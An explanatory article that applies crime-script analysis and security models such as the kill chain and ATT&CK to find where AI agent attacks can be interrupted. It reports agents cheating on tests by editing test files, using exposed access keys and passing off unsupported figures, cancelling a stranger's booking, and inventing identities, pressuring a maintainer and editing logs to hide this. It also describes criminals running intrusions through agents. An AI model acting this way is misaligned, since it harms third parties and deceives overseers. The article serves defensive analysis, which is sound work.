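# Using crime scripts to find where an AI agent's attack can be interrupted

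## What is a crime script, and why write one for an AI agent?

Crime script analysis is a method in criminology for describing an offence as an ordered series of steps, along with the people, tools and conditions that each step needs. It is meant to help people stop offences, because someone who knows what a step needs may be able to take it away before the offence is complete. Criminologists have written scripts for many crimes, including drug manufacture, illegal waste disposal, wildlife trafficking and credit card fraud. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applied the same approach to AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. It did so after agents under training or evaluation at several organisations had reached external computer systems without anyone directing them to.

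Joyriding, the theft of a car for a short drive, is a simple first example. The thief gets tools and perhaps a companion, enters a car park, loiters without attracting attention, picks a car without an alarm, breaks in and starts the engine, drives out past whoever watches the exit, and later abandons the car. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35*, a guide for crime analysts, pairs each of these seven stages with a way to obstruct it. Governments can control sales of duplicate keys and electronic scanners. The owner of the car park can put up barriers, limit the number of entrances and send patrols past anyone who loiters. An immobiliser stops a thief already in the driving seat, and police who watch the places where stolen cars are usually dumped may catch the thief after the drive.

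Taking the car, which most people would call the crime, is one of the seven stages. Anyone who looks only at that stage will think about locks and alarms. The other six involve people who never touch the car, such as the key seller and the exit attendant, and the available measures vary widely in reach. An immobiliser protects one vehicle, a barrier protects every vehicle in the car park, and a tracking device helps only after the car is gone. An intervention point is a step at which someone could detect, delay or block the sequence, and the main reason for writing a script is to find more of these points.

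### From restaurants to robberies

Criminologists borrowed the idea of a script from work on the border of psychology and artificial intelligence. *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (Schank and Abelson, 1977) examines how people and computers understand stories. Someone who reads that a woman ordered soup and later paid the bill assumes, without being told, that she ate the soup. A computer can make the same inference only if it has stored knowledge of how restaurant visits go: enter, wait for a seat, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay, leave. Schank and Abelson called such knowledge a script, "a predetermined, stereotyped sequence of actions that defines a well-known situation".

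Bower and colleagues (1979) listed the parts of the restaurant script as roles, props, conditions for starting, a standard sequence of scenes and some normal results. Each action in that sequence enables the next. Prevention depends on this link, because blocking an early action also blocks the later actions it would have enabled.

The criminologist Derek Cornish applied the idea to crime in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). He observed that people who designed preventive measures had to work from incomplete information. They tended to concentrate on a few points, such as how offenders choose a target, and for many crimes nobody had collected much information about the rest. Police who dealt with professional car theft, for example, might study how thieves disguised vehicles, which helped with detection, and pay less attention to facts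 that could have prevented the theft. Cornish proposed a universal script, a standard set of scenes that an analyst tries to fill in for any offence. Any scene left blank shows the analyst what information is missing.

The universal script has nine scenes. The table briefly explains each one and gives an example from a fraud committed by an employee. Dehghanniri and Borrion use this case in *Toward a More Structured Crime Modelling Method* and took it from earlier work by Willison and Siponen.

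| Scene | What the offender does | Example: an employee's invoice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Gets what the offence needs, often somewhere else | Deliberately gains access to the organisation |
| 2. Entry | Enters the setting | Already has an employee's authorisation |
| 3. Pre-condition | Waits for the right circumstances, or creates them | Waits until colleagues leave their offices |
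| 4. Instrumental pre-condition | Selects or reaches a target | Gets access to a colleague's computer |
| 5. Instrumental initiation | Begins to act on the target | Opens the programs |
| 6. Instrumental actualisation | Puts in place what the main act requires | Creates a false customer account |
| 7. Doing | Carries out the main act | Authorises fictitious invoices |
| 8. Post-condition | Deals with the immediate aftermath | Closes the application |
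| 9. Exit | Leaves the setting | Logs out of the system |

The three "instrumental" scenes can be hard to tell apart, and *Rewriting the Script* (Ekblom and Gill, 2015) criticizes the approach's psychological foundation as unclear and too narrow. The approach still works well enough as a checklist. In the fraud above, for instance, the second scene takes no effort because the employer has already given the offender access. Similarly, an AI agent often starts with accounts and permissions that its operator gave it for legitimate work.

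The scenes also fit offences that have no physical setting. Hutchings and Pastrana (2019), in *Understanding eWhoring*, used all nine to describe an online fraud in which people pose as a partner in virtual sexual encounters and sell typically stolen images of someone else. They analysed 6,519 posts from underground forum discussions in which fraudsters taught each other the trade. In this script, preparation means learning the techniques, entry means obtaining images, and the pre-condition is a false identity with a backstory. The fraud runs through email, dating sites, classified advertisements and payment services, so a company that provides only one of these sees only part of it. Computer security has a similar method, the cyber kill chain, which divides an intrusion into a fixed series of stages.

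### Tracks, cast, props and locations

A script can have several variants, called tracks, which reach the same end in different ways. Eating in a cafeteria and eating in an expensive restaurant are two tracks of the restaurant script. In Cornish's scheme, subway mugging is one track of robbery from the person, which belongs to the wider family of robbery. Joyriding also has tracks, since some thieves need transport and others take a fast car to show off their driving. The two groups may choose different vehicles, so a measure that protects sports cars could fail to stop thieves who need transport. Cornish therefore advised analysts to begin with one specific instance of a crime and generalise slowly.

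The number of possible tracks through a script grows quickly as scenes and options are added. Cornish illustrated this with "ringing", in which professionals steal a car, conceal it, disguise it, find a buyer and hand it over. If each of these five scenes can be done in two ways, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible tracks from theft to sale. With three ways for each scene, there are 243. Most of these are only theoretical. Cornish compared them to the combinations on a slot machine, few of which win, and experienced offenders settle on a handful that they know work.

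The same arithmetic is useful for preventing the crime. If all 32 routes are workable and police shut down one of the two methods of disguise, 16 routes remain. If they find a measure that defeats both methods, no routes are left. A choke point is an intervention point that all or most known routes have to pass through, and a good script should help distinguish choke points from steps that offenders can easily avoid.

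For each scene, an analyst records the cast, props and locations as well as the actions. The cast includes victims and bystanders as well as offenders. Props are the objects that the action requires, such as a getaway car or a stolen document. One location may serve several crimes. For example, a poorly supervised car park can attract both joyriders and thieves who resell cars under false identities.

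A waiter knows the restaurant script and helps carry it out, whereas the victim of a crime may be an unwilling participant or may not know that anything is happening. Offenders work in a hostile environment and learn detours and alternatives as they meet obstacles. Cornish took this to be one of the main ways crime scripts grow, so any written script will go out of date.

### Changing the setting instead of the offender

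Scripts serve a broader approach called situational crime prevention, which reduces crime by changing the immediate setting and its opportunities rather than the offender's character. A speed hump, for example, slows drivers whatever their reasons for speeding. Ronald Clarke, in *Situational Crime Prevention* (1980), contrasted this approach with the conventional view that prevention must remove the root causes of offending, for example by creating jobs for unemployed young people. On that view, physical measures only suppress an impulse that will come out later in another form. Situational measures make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding, and Cornish and Clarke (2003) sorted them into 25 techniques. Nobody has to identify an offender before putting one in place. The offender's aim still matters, because a thief who wants a joyride and a thief who wants a car to export follow different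 scripts, but the preventer doesn't need to explain where that aim came from or change it.

This is an attractive starting point for AI agents, whose reasons for acting are hard to establish and whose statements about themselves can mislead. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) first gave seven AI models written dilemmas about taking shortcuts at work. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 case out of 700. Ozer and Nti then had five of the models work as agents on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so an honest solution could not pass them all. An agent cheated if it edited the test file or wrote code to satisfy the faulty test. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had endorsed no shortcuts in the dilemmas, cheated in 86% of its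 attempts, and models from Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 69% and 65%.

Ozer and Nti then added one sentence to the instructions, saying that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts that followed. Eighty of those attempts came from the two Claude models, which had not cheated before either. The other 200 came from models that had cheated at least 65% of the time, and they stopped without anyone retraining them or finding out why they had cheated.

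This result calls for caution because the researchers added the condition after their registered experiment. The sentence also resolved a real conflict in the instructions, which had also said that a task counted as finished when every test passed. Adding it is therefore closer to removing an excuse than to making the act harder. The researchers also tested a notice that a human auditor would review every file change, but it had no effect that survived statistical correction for the number of comparisons. The setting can therefore matter a great deal to what an agent does, though a measure that sounds sensible for people may have little effect on an agent.

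### Agents, channels and two kinds of case

Definitions of an agent vary. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, uses an older definition from computer science that requires autonomy, social ability, reaction to the environment and some initiative. For prevention, the important difference is between an agent and a chatbot that only answers questions. *When AI Agents Recruit* points out that an agent can plan, use digital tools, break a task into parts, retain context and coordinate other agents under it. It can therefore carry out a whole attack chain, the sequence of actions that leads from its starting position to a harmful result.

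An agent acts through channels, which are media such as computer networks, shared files, email, payments or people hired to do something. In the incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid collected, agents left messages for each other in a package repository (a store of software components that programmers download), registered disposable email addresses, tried to make payments, and invented identities to win over the human maintainer of a software project. Each channel has an owner or operator who may be able to interrupt the attack. Channels play roughly the same role in an agent's script as locations do in a car thief's, except that an agent can use several within minutes.

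Two kinds of case call for a script. In the first, a criminal directs the agent. Jakubski argues that such agents are highly adaptive tools, not a new class of autonomous perpetrators. In the second, an agent crosses a boundary unprompted while pursuing a legitimately assigned task. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount an example from May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model was assigned to find earnings data for a county. When ordinary retrieval failed, the model tried disposable email addresses, searched for access keys that other people had accidentally exposed, logged in with one of them and failed again. It then supplied nine figures that it claimed to have copied from a chart.

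The two kinds of script can have similar middle scenes, since a stolen access key gives the same access in both, but they begin and end differently. A criminal has to choose a victim, set up the agent and eventually turn the result into money, and each step may expose a person whom police or a bank can stop. When an agent strays from an assigned task, its developer or operator has already done the preparation by choosing the task and granting the tools, and there may be no proceeds to trace. More of the opportunities for prevention then lie with the developer or operator.

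"Offender" here means only the person or agent that carries out the steps in a script. It does not imply intent or legal guilt, since calling an agent an offender in that sense could suggest more than the evidence supports. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe the agents in their study as "deviant, not criminal", because the agents departed from rules without the intent that criminal law assumes. Campedelli distinguishes between deviant behaviour, which departs from expectations, unlawful behaviour, which breaks a codified rule, and criminal behaviour, which falls under criminal law.

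### How to write and use the script

For a method with so many users, crime scripting has few written instructions. Dehghanniri and Borrion searched 473 studies and found details of the scripting process in 83 of them. None of the 83 explicitly dealt with how to evaluate a finished script, although several acknowledged the need. From what they found, Dehghanniri and Borrion assembled a procedure of eight stages, which runs from defining the problem to evaluating the result. Applied to agents, and with prevention as the aim, the work comes down to six steps:

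1. **Gather cases.** Failed and abandoned attempts belong in the collection, because they show where a sequence is fragile. Developers, victims and outside investigators may each hold a different part of the record.
2. **Write the scenes.** The analyst starts from one incident in detail and adds others to the same track only where their steps really match.
3. **List the requirements.** For every scene this means the cast, props and locations, and for an agent also the permissions and channels it uses.
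4. **Find the intervention points.** At each one a preventer has three broad options. Monitoring means observing the agent's actions or reasoning so that someone can respond. Friction adds time, cost or an approval to a step without forbidding it. A capability limit restricts the agent's tools, permissions, access or computing budget.
5. **Compare them.** A cheap measure that blocks one route out of many may be worth less than an expensive one at a choke point, and either may get in the way of legitimate work.
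6. **Check for displacement.** This is a shift to another route, target, time, method or offender after someone has blocked the first. When OpenAI rebuilt the package repository that its agents had turned into a message board, it erased the board, and within four days agents had set up another.

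## How does a crime script differ from a cyber kill chain?

The cyber kill chain has the same preventive aim as a crime script but a different origin. It comes from Lockheed Martin, an American defence company whose analysts were dealing with spies who broke into networks by email. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) took the name from US military doctrine, in which a kill chain runs from finding a target to assessing the effects of the strike. A failure at any stage interrupts the whole process, and the paper applied this reasoning to intruders, who also have to complete every stage. It also cites work by Willison and Siponen that applied situational crime prevention, a criminological approach, to dishonest employees.

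Security teams at the time usually responded after a break-in and looked for the flaw that had let the intruder in. Hutchins and colleagues thought this was too late against well-funded groups that might keep trying for years. They wanted defenders to reconstruct every attempt from the beginning, including failed ones, and use what they learned against the next one.

### Seven stages and six defensive actions

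Hutchins and colleagues asked how a defender could use six actions at each stage of an intrusion: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. These actions also come from military doctrine. Patching a software flaw, for example, denies the intruder any use of it, while a disruptive measure takes effect once the intruder's action has started.

| Stage | What the intruder does | Defences listed |
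|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Detect: website analytics. Deny: firewall rules |
| 2. Weaponization | Packs malicious code into a file, such as a PDF | Detect: network intrusion detection. Deny: network intrusion prevention |
| 3. Delivery | Sends the file, often by email | Detect: a vigilant user. Deny: web filtering. Disrupt: antivirus scanning in transit. Degrade: queuing |
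| 4. Exploitation | Gets the code to run, through a software flaw or by fooling a user | Detect: monitoring on the computer. Deny: patching. Disrupt: blocking code from running in protected memory |
| 5. Installation | Adds a backdoor for continued access | Detect: monitoring on the computer. Deny: confining programs to part of the system. Disrupt: antivirus software |
| 6. Command and control | Directs the infected computer from outside | Detect: network intrusion detection. Deny: firewall rules. Disrupt: network intrusion prevention. Degrade: slowing the connection. Deceive: redirecting it |
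| 7. Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data, or moves to other computers | Detect: audit logs. Degrade: limiting network capacity. Deceive: a decoy system |

Hutchins and colleagues set the kill chain's seven stages against six defensive actions in a grid and filled 22 of its 42 cells. They listed nothing under "destroy". A company that fills in the grid for its own network can see where it has no defence, much as a blank scene in Cornish's universal script reveals a gap.

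The best-known claim in the paper is that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". Hutchins and colleagues illustrated it with three emails that Lockheed Martin received in March 2009. The first was about an aerospace association, and the second, a day later, advertised a missile defence conference. The third, on 23 March, had the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup" and an attachment that exploited a PowerPoint flaw previously unknown to Microsoft and the defenders. By then the attackers had changed the sender, recipients, bait and exploit, but they had kept the same backdoor and control server and reused an internet address from the second attempt, and the defenders stopped the email at delivery.

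The claim is right for a single attempt, as long as the intruder has no other way past the blocked stage. But one defence may not be enough against a persistent attacker, and these attackers came back twice in three weeks. Hutchins and colleagues wanted defences at as many stages as possible, so that an attacker who changed one part of an attack would still be caught at another stage. Their evidence is a case the company chose to illustrate its own method, and they give no count of the attacks that got through.

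The strategy also depends on attackers reusing their tools, which they do because new ones cost money. AI agents may weaken this assumption. Elastic, a security software company, analysed the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and noted that an agent can try many variations cheaply. The agent in that case kept moving its command and control between public services. Recognising a channel the attacker has already used helps a defender less when the attacker can cheaply switch to another.

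### From a catalogue of techniques to a branching map

The kill chain gives a defender only a broad idea of what to look for, because a stage such as "installation" could mean hundreds of different actions on a computer. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, built a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK, which Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) described in *MITRE ATT&CK*. It draws largely on public reports of real intrusions and sorts what intruders do by tactic, the purpose of an action, and technique, the means of achieving it. For example, ATT&CK puts deleting files under "defense evasion" when the intruder wants to hide evidence, and under "impact" when the aim is to cripple a company.

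ATT&CK had 96 techniques under nine tactics when MITRE released it in 2015. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 703 detection strategies for business networks as of October 2026. The new entries include techniques that use or target AI.

Strom and colleagues warned against using the catalogue as a checklist. Intruders look up a computer's network settings, but so do administrators fixing a connection, so alerting on every lookup would be useless. Logging in with a valid account is even harder to judge. An AI agent that misuses permissions its operator gave it poses the same difficulty, since each action may look like ordinary work.

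ATT&CK doesn't put the techniques in order. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense maintains Attack Flow for that purpose, a language and drawing tool for linking actions into a diagram. According to the Center's *Introduction*, an arrow between two actions means that the second cannot happen until the first succeeds. This is stricter than one action merely coming before the other, and Bower and colleagues found the same link in the restaurant script.

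An analyst can also record what the attacker does after a failure. In one of the Center's examples, an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password, then logs in if it works or tries passwords against accounts if it fails. Where several paths join, the analyst marks whether the attacker needs all of them (AND) or only one (OR). This makes choke points easier to find, because blocking one path stops the attacker at an AND but leaves the other paths open at an OR. MITRE Engenuity's *Purple Teaming with Attack Flow*, a practitioner's presentation, includes a repeating cycle in its diagram and recommends concentrating on choke points and early techniques instead of defending against everything.

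The fourth version of Attack Flow uses AI to draft a diagram from a written report (Cunningham and Robbins, *Attack Flow*, 2026). It also suggests techniques the analyst may have missed and attaches relevant defences from ATT&CK. The analyst still has to check the draft against the evidence.

The new version also works with a separate catalogue for fraud, the MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (F3), which Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026) presented in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*. ATT&CK had no entries for how criminals prepare accounts, manipulate transactions or turn stolen assets into money. F3 adds two tactics, "positioning" and "monetization", to cover these actions.

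### A crime script for a fraudulent email

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, applied crime scripting to business email compromise in August 2026. In this fraud, someone with authority to make payments gets an urgent request that seems to come from a superior. The FBI linked more than $3 billion of losses in 2025 to complaints about this fraud, according to Skadden's *The Rising Tide of AI-Enabled Social Engineering Scams* (2026).

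The Talos script grew out of a small case described in Cisco Talos' *The democratisation of business email compromise fraud*. The treasurer of a volunteer-run community association received an email that appeared to be from the chair, asking for a bank transfer. The names were correct and the sum was in line with the association's usual spending. But the reason seemed vague and the tone slightly off, so the treasurer phoned the chair, who knew nothing about the request.

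Criminals used to aim this fraud at large organisations because they had to research whom to target, whom to impersonate and what plausible reason to give for the payment. This research makes up the first four steps of the script, and Talos argues that AI can automate all four. AI can also tailor the message to the recipient, which is the fifth step.

Cheaper research puts small organisations at risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fraudster spends $500 worth of time on each target and one target in 50 pays. Each successful fraud has to bring in $500 × 50 = $25,000 to cover the research, which rules out most community associations. If AI cuts the cost to $2 per target and the success rate stays the same, the fraudster breaks even at $100 per successful fraud.

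Talos proposes an intervention for every part of the script up to the payment:

- **Research (steps 1–4).** Defenders create fictitious organisations with a public presence that AI agents can find. These have no real business, so a message sent to one exposes its sender, whom email services can then block.
- **Writing the message (step 5).** AI providers look for repeated patterns of research on targets and of deceptive messages. Talos concedes that a single malicious request is hard to tell from a legitimate one.
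- **Delivery (step 6).** Email services limit or block accounts that behave oddly or send unusually large volumes.
- **The victim's response (step 7).** Organisations train staff to recognise the fraud, require purchase orders that someone verifies, and delay payments.

The fictitious organisations help to identify a sender but don't stop the research, so their value depends on someone blocking that sender before the messages reach real victims.

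Talos calls delivery "the most effective disruption point". This is reasonable, since every message has to reach its victim and an email service can protect many people at once. But Talos gives no measurements to support the claim, such as the share of fraudulent messages stopped, the number of legitimate messages blocked by mistake, or a comparison with the cost of verifying payments.

Other evidence suggests that delivery is harder to block than the script implies. In *Parasitizing trust*, Brown (2026) reported that Talos had seen attackers abuse more than 25 legitimate platforms in a year, including collaboration, file-sharing and payment services. Some fraudulent emails also come from a colleague's real account that a criminal has broken into, so the sender's good reputation helps the fraud. Although every attack has a delivery step, no single company controls all the delivery routes.

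*Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign that Microsoft found in August 2026. The attackers sent more than a million messages and asked for nearly $50,000 at a time. That volume should give email services something to notice, but the attackers spread the messages across several third-party services, so each service may have seen only part of the campaign. The sums also show that criminals can use AI to reach more victims without moving to smaller ones.

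### The models side by side

The table compares the four approaches as their developers describe them. Individual analysts may use them more flexibly.

| | Kill chain | ATT&CK | Attack Flow | Crime script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Order of steps** | One fixed sequence | None; techniques grouped by purpose | Branches and loops | Usually a sequence, with tracks for variants |
| **Technical or social steps** | Mostly technical, though fooling a user counts | Mostly technical, including deceptive emails | Any, usually taken from ATT&CK | Both |
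| **Decisions recorded** | None | None | What the attacker does after success or failure | Choices of victim, method and timing |
| **Before entry** | Reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery | Research and gathering resources | Starts with research, gathering resources or first access | Any preparation, including offline |
| **After the harm** | Nothing | Nothing about proceeds, which F3 covers | Normally ends with the harm; can include F3 | Aftermath and exit, including laundering money |
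| **Who can read it** | Security staff | Security staff and software | Security staff and software, with simpler views for managers | Anyone, if the writer avoids jargon |

The last row is open to dispute. Talos says Attack Flow diagrams can be daunting for people without technical training, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Overview* lists communication with executives among Attack Flow's uses, and the 2026 version has a simplified view for presentations. Neither organisation reports testing how well non-technical readers understand a diagram or a script.

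### Is the kill chain too rigid?

Talos also repeats a common criticism of the kill chain, that its fixed sequence of seven steps is too rigid for many attacks. Talos's own example only partly supports this. Research and delivery have obvious places in the chain, and writing the message corresponds loosely to weaponization. Hutchins and colleagues allowed exploitation to include deceiving a person, so the treasurer's mistake would fit there. Installation and command and control have no counterpart, because the fraudster needs no backdoor if the treasurer sends the money.

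The kill chain is hard to apply to this fraud because two of its seven stages describe malicious software, which the fraud doesn't need. The order of the stages is not a problem here, and Talos also numbers the steps of its own script. Hutchins and colleagues wrote the chain for computer espionage and suggested only that it might extend to other problems.

The criticism is stronger for a long intrusion. Once inside, an attacker may search for passwords, fail, try another computer and search again. The kill chain puts all of this into its last stage, "actions on objectives", although a defender might have had dozens of chances to interrupt it. This problem is more serious with AI agents because they can retry quickly. For example, the OpenAI model that searched for a county's earnings data kept switching methods as each one failed.

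Crime scripts, like cyber kill chains, often show an attack only as a sequence of steps. *Examining the cyclical nature of crimes* (2024) presents a script of data theft, based on interviews with cybersecurity experts, in which attackers can loop back to earlier phases. The paper contrasts this script with earlier cybercrime scripts and the security industry's models, which had shown only a sequence. An analyst who only wants to draw branches and loops can already do so in Attack Flow, without a crime script.

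### What a script adds, and what it lacks

A crime script is more useful for identifying the people and circumstances that an attack depends on. ATT&CK considers what a technique requires, but Strom and colleagues give examples such as files, permissions and changes to system settings. The email fraud also requires a treasurer who can pay without a second signature, a chair whose name is public, and an account to receive the money. None of these is a computer fault, and the association could remove the first by changing its rules.

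F3 closes some of this gap. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) requires an incident to involve at least one digital technique, and it includes only techniques whose effects the financial institution can see. The first version is also written from the viewpoint of banks. These rules suit a bank's investigators, who need evidence they can search for, but a crime script can also include a meeting in person or a conversation the bank never learns about.

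Crime scripts can also include decisions that attackers make before anything has failed. A fraudster may pass over an association that requires two signatures, and security software won't record that choice because no attack began. The analyst has to guess at such decisions unless there is evidence of them, such as interviews, forum posts or, for an agent, its logs and written reasoning.

The people in a script can be preventers as well as victims. In the community association's case, a treasurer stopped the fraud by telephone. Talos's script includes no intervention after the victim responds, although its earlier account describes how criminals pass the money through other people's accounts and then move it quickly. A fuller script would include the banks that handle those transfers and how long they have to freeze the money.

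Crime scripts lack technical precision. "The agent obtains a password" is clear to a manager, but a computer can't search for it. Elastic matched the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to numbered ATT&CK techniques and to detection rules that its customers can switch on. One type of rule raises an alert when a program that should only be processing data starts running system commands. Software can check for this continuously on thousands of machines. Elastic sells the product and chose the rules after the intrusion, using public accounts of it, so the exercise doesn't prove that the rules would have stopped the agent. Defenders can still test these rules, unlike a sentence in a script.

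Talos recommends using crime scripts alongside ATT&CK, and the two are easy to combine. An analyst can first describe the email fraud in plain language, then label the delivery step T1566, the ATT&CK number for phishing, and attach the detection strategies that MITRE lists for it. The treasurer's phone call would remain an ordinary written instruction to call the chair on a number the association already has.

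## What do documented agent incidents show?

Someone writing a crime script for an AI agent can use cases from developers and evaluators, who record agents that overstep in tests or ordinary work, and from security companies, which record intrusions that criminals launched. An evaluator often has the agent's full log, including its written reasoning, but the agent may have done little or no harm. An investigator at a hacked company sees real harm but may have to work out from traces which steps an agent took.

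### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had listed 44 cases by mid-2026, before the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Of these, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR scores each incident on two scales, defined in its *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception is whatever the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to the user. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. They range from staying within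 the bounds of the task to resisting people who are investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. The tiers are useful for prevention because they indicate what kind of measure might have worked.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if someone applied it.

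That conclusion is encouraging, but it has two weaknesses. A reviewer who reads a log the next morning may catch the agent too late to stop it. The catalogue also includes only incidents that somebody noticed. An agent that wiped its own logs would be less likely to appear there, so the finding can't rule out better-hidden incidents.

METR also found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. These findings suggest that the scene to watch in a script is the one where ordinary methods have just failed.

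### Agents that overstepped unprompted

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant exploited a security flaw to reserve places for him months further ahead than the booking system allowed. When he then asked it to move him up a waitlist, it found that customers could cancel each other's reservations and removed a stranger from the list.

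This script has very short opening scenes. The man prepared the act by making a request, and the assistant entered through a system that customers use every day. It then looked for a flaw, found one and used it. The company that runs the booking system could have prevented the cancellation with a single rule allowing only the customer who made a reservation to cancel it. The man could have told his assistant to leave other people's bookings alone, but only if he had foreseen that it might interfere with them.

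The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a more elaborate case in August 2026. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes the test, in which agents attempted a cybersecurity challenge. The institute had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In 122 runs with seven models, it identified 19 actions outside the test's intended scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

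The most serious sequence came from Mythos 5, whose target was a real open-source software project. It breaks down into five scenes, each with its own requirements:

1. **Research.** The agent looked up the people who maintain the project. It needed internet access and public information about them.
2. **Cover.** It created fake online identities, which required services that would accept them.
3. **Approach.** It tried to pressure one maintainer into approving malicious code. It needed a way to contact that person and a project that takes contributions from strangers.
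4. **Concealment.** When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This only works where a user can change old entries.
5. **Return.** It considered coming back under a new identity, which would have needed another account.

The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, but general monitoring had picked up unusual network traffic. The two safeguards that worked, the maintainer's review and general monitoring, were ordinary ones that didn't depend on knowing that an AI agent was involved.

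Researchers disagree about how much can be learned about agents from such tests. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind an incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers have repeatedly used unauthorised methods when these looked useful. Mitchell's explanation fits much of the institute's test, which had permissive settings and some badly configured prompts. It is a weaker explanation for the runs in which the agent exceeded its instructions even though it could have completed the task as intended.

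Both views are useful for writing a crime script. Mitchell's focuses on preparation, when people choose the agent's task, tools and access. Hobbhahn's concerns the later scenes, where the agent chooses between an authorised route and a forbidden one.

Agents have reached outside systems in at least three ways, according to Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's and Meta's tests were accidentally connected to the internet, and the UK institute's test was connected deliberately. In Meta's case, a testing error put a model online, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. The three ways are separate tracks with different entry scenes, and a stronger sandbox would address only the escape from containment. Martin argues that the shared failure was a lack of monitoring.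 If so, monitoring is a better candidate for a choke point than containment, provided it works quickly enough.

### Intrusions that a person launched

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports findings from more than 10 criminal campaigns that Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked between July and September 2026. According to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), each campaign began when an attacker used a flaw in a website to plant a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder send commands to the server. The attacker then handed the intrusion to an agent.

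The median gap between commands fell about 17-fold when the agent took over, from 23.9 seconds under a person's control to 1.4 seconds. In one attack, the agent ran roughly 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days. Another campaign lasted 12 days. A defender who is too slow to react between two commands may still have hours to remove the web shell between bursts of activity.

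Agents in these campaigns also kept going after failures. One tried five ways of gaining higher privileges on a computer. Another, in the cloud systems of an American hospitality and gaming company, failed to get credentials through an older service, switched to the newer version and succeeded. Closing one of two routes to the same credentials therefore delays such an agent very little.

The agents labelled groups of commands with section headers in every campaign, and in more than half they left notes in their scripts explaining their reasoning. Defenders can search for these traces, although attackers could probably tell an agent not to leave them. The figures may also overstate how well the method works, because an agent that worked slowly and left no notes would be easier to mistake for a person and leave out of the count.

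Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers a separate campaign that used Cairn, an open-source framework for coordinating AI agents. Human operators ran the campaign, although the title calls the AI autonomous. They carried out 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access or retrieved data at 10 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026).

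Google's investigators found a similar division of labour in a case they disclosed in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, probably after money, who broke into an organisation's cloud system and then built a set of agents from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, and fixed errors and changed internet addresses without an operator.

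By the end of October, attackers no longer had to assemble such a system themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises companies on resisting frameworks that automate much of an intrusion. ARTEX, the best known of them, came out in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security testing. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains how it works. An operator enters a target and an objective, a planner agent divides the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. ARTEX records their findings in a shared graph so that later tasks can build on earlier ones.

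ARTEX can also carry out the break-in, which people did in Unit 42's web-shell campaigns and in Google's September case. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists activity from reconnaissance and first access to data theft. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information about some 67,000 people. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) also reports this shift from people to AI carrying out the break-in.

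The FBI's alert also reports that security software on individual computers blocked ARTEX's attempts to reach the servers that control accounts across a Windows network. Separately, it reports that the agents listed Windows machines that lacked one such product. These observations suggest that the software works where a company has installed it, and that agents look for machines without it.

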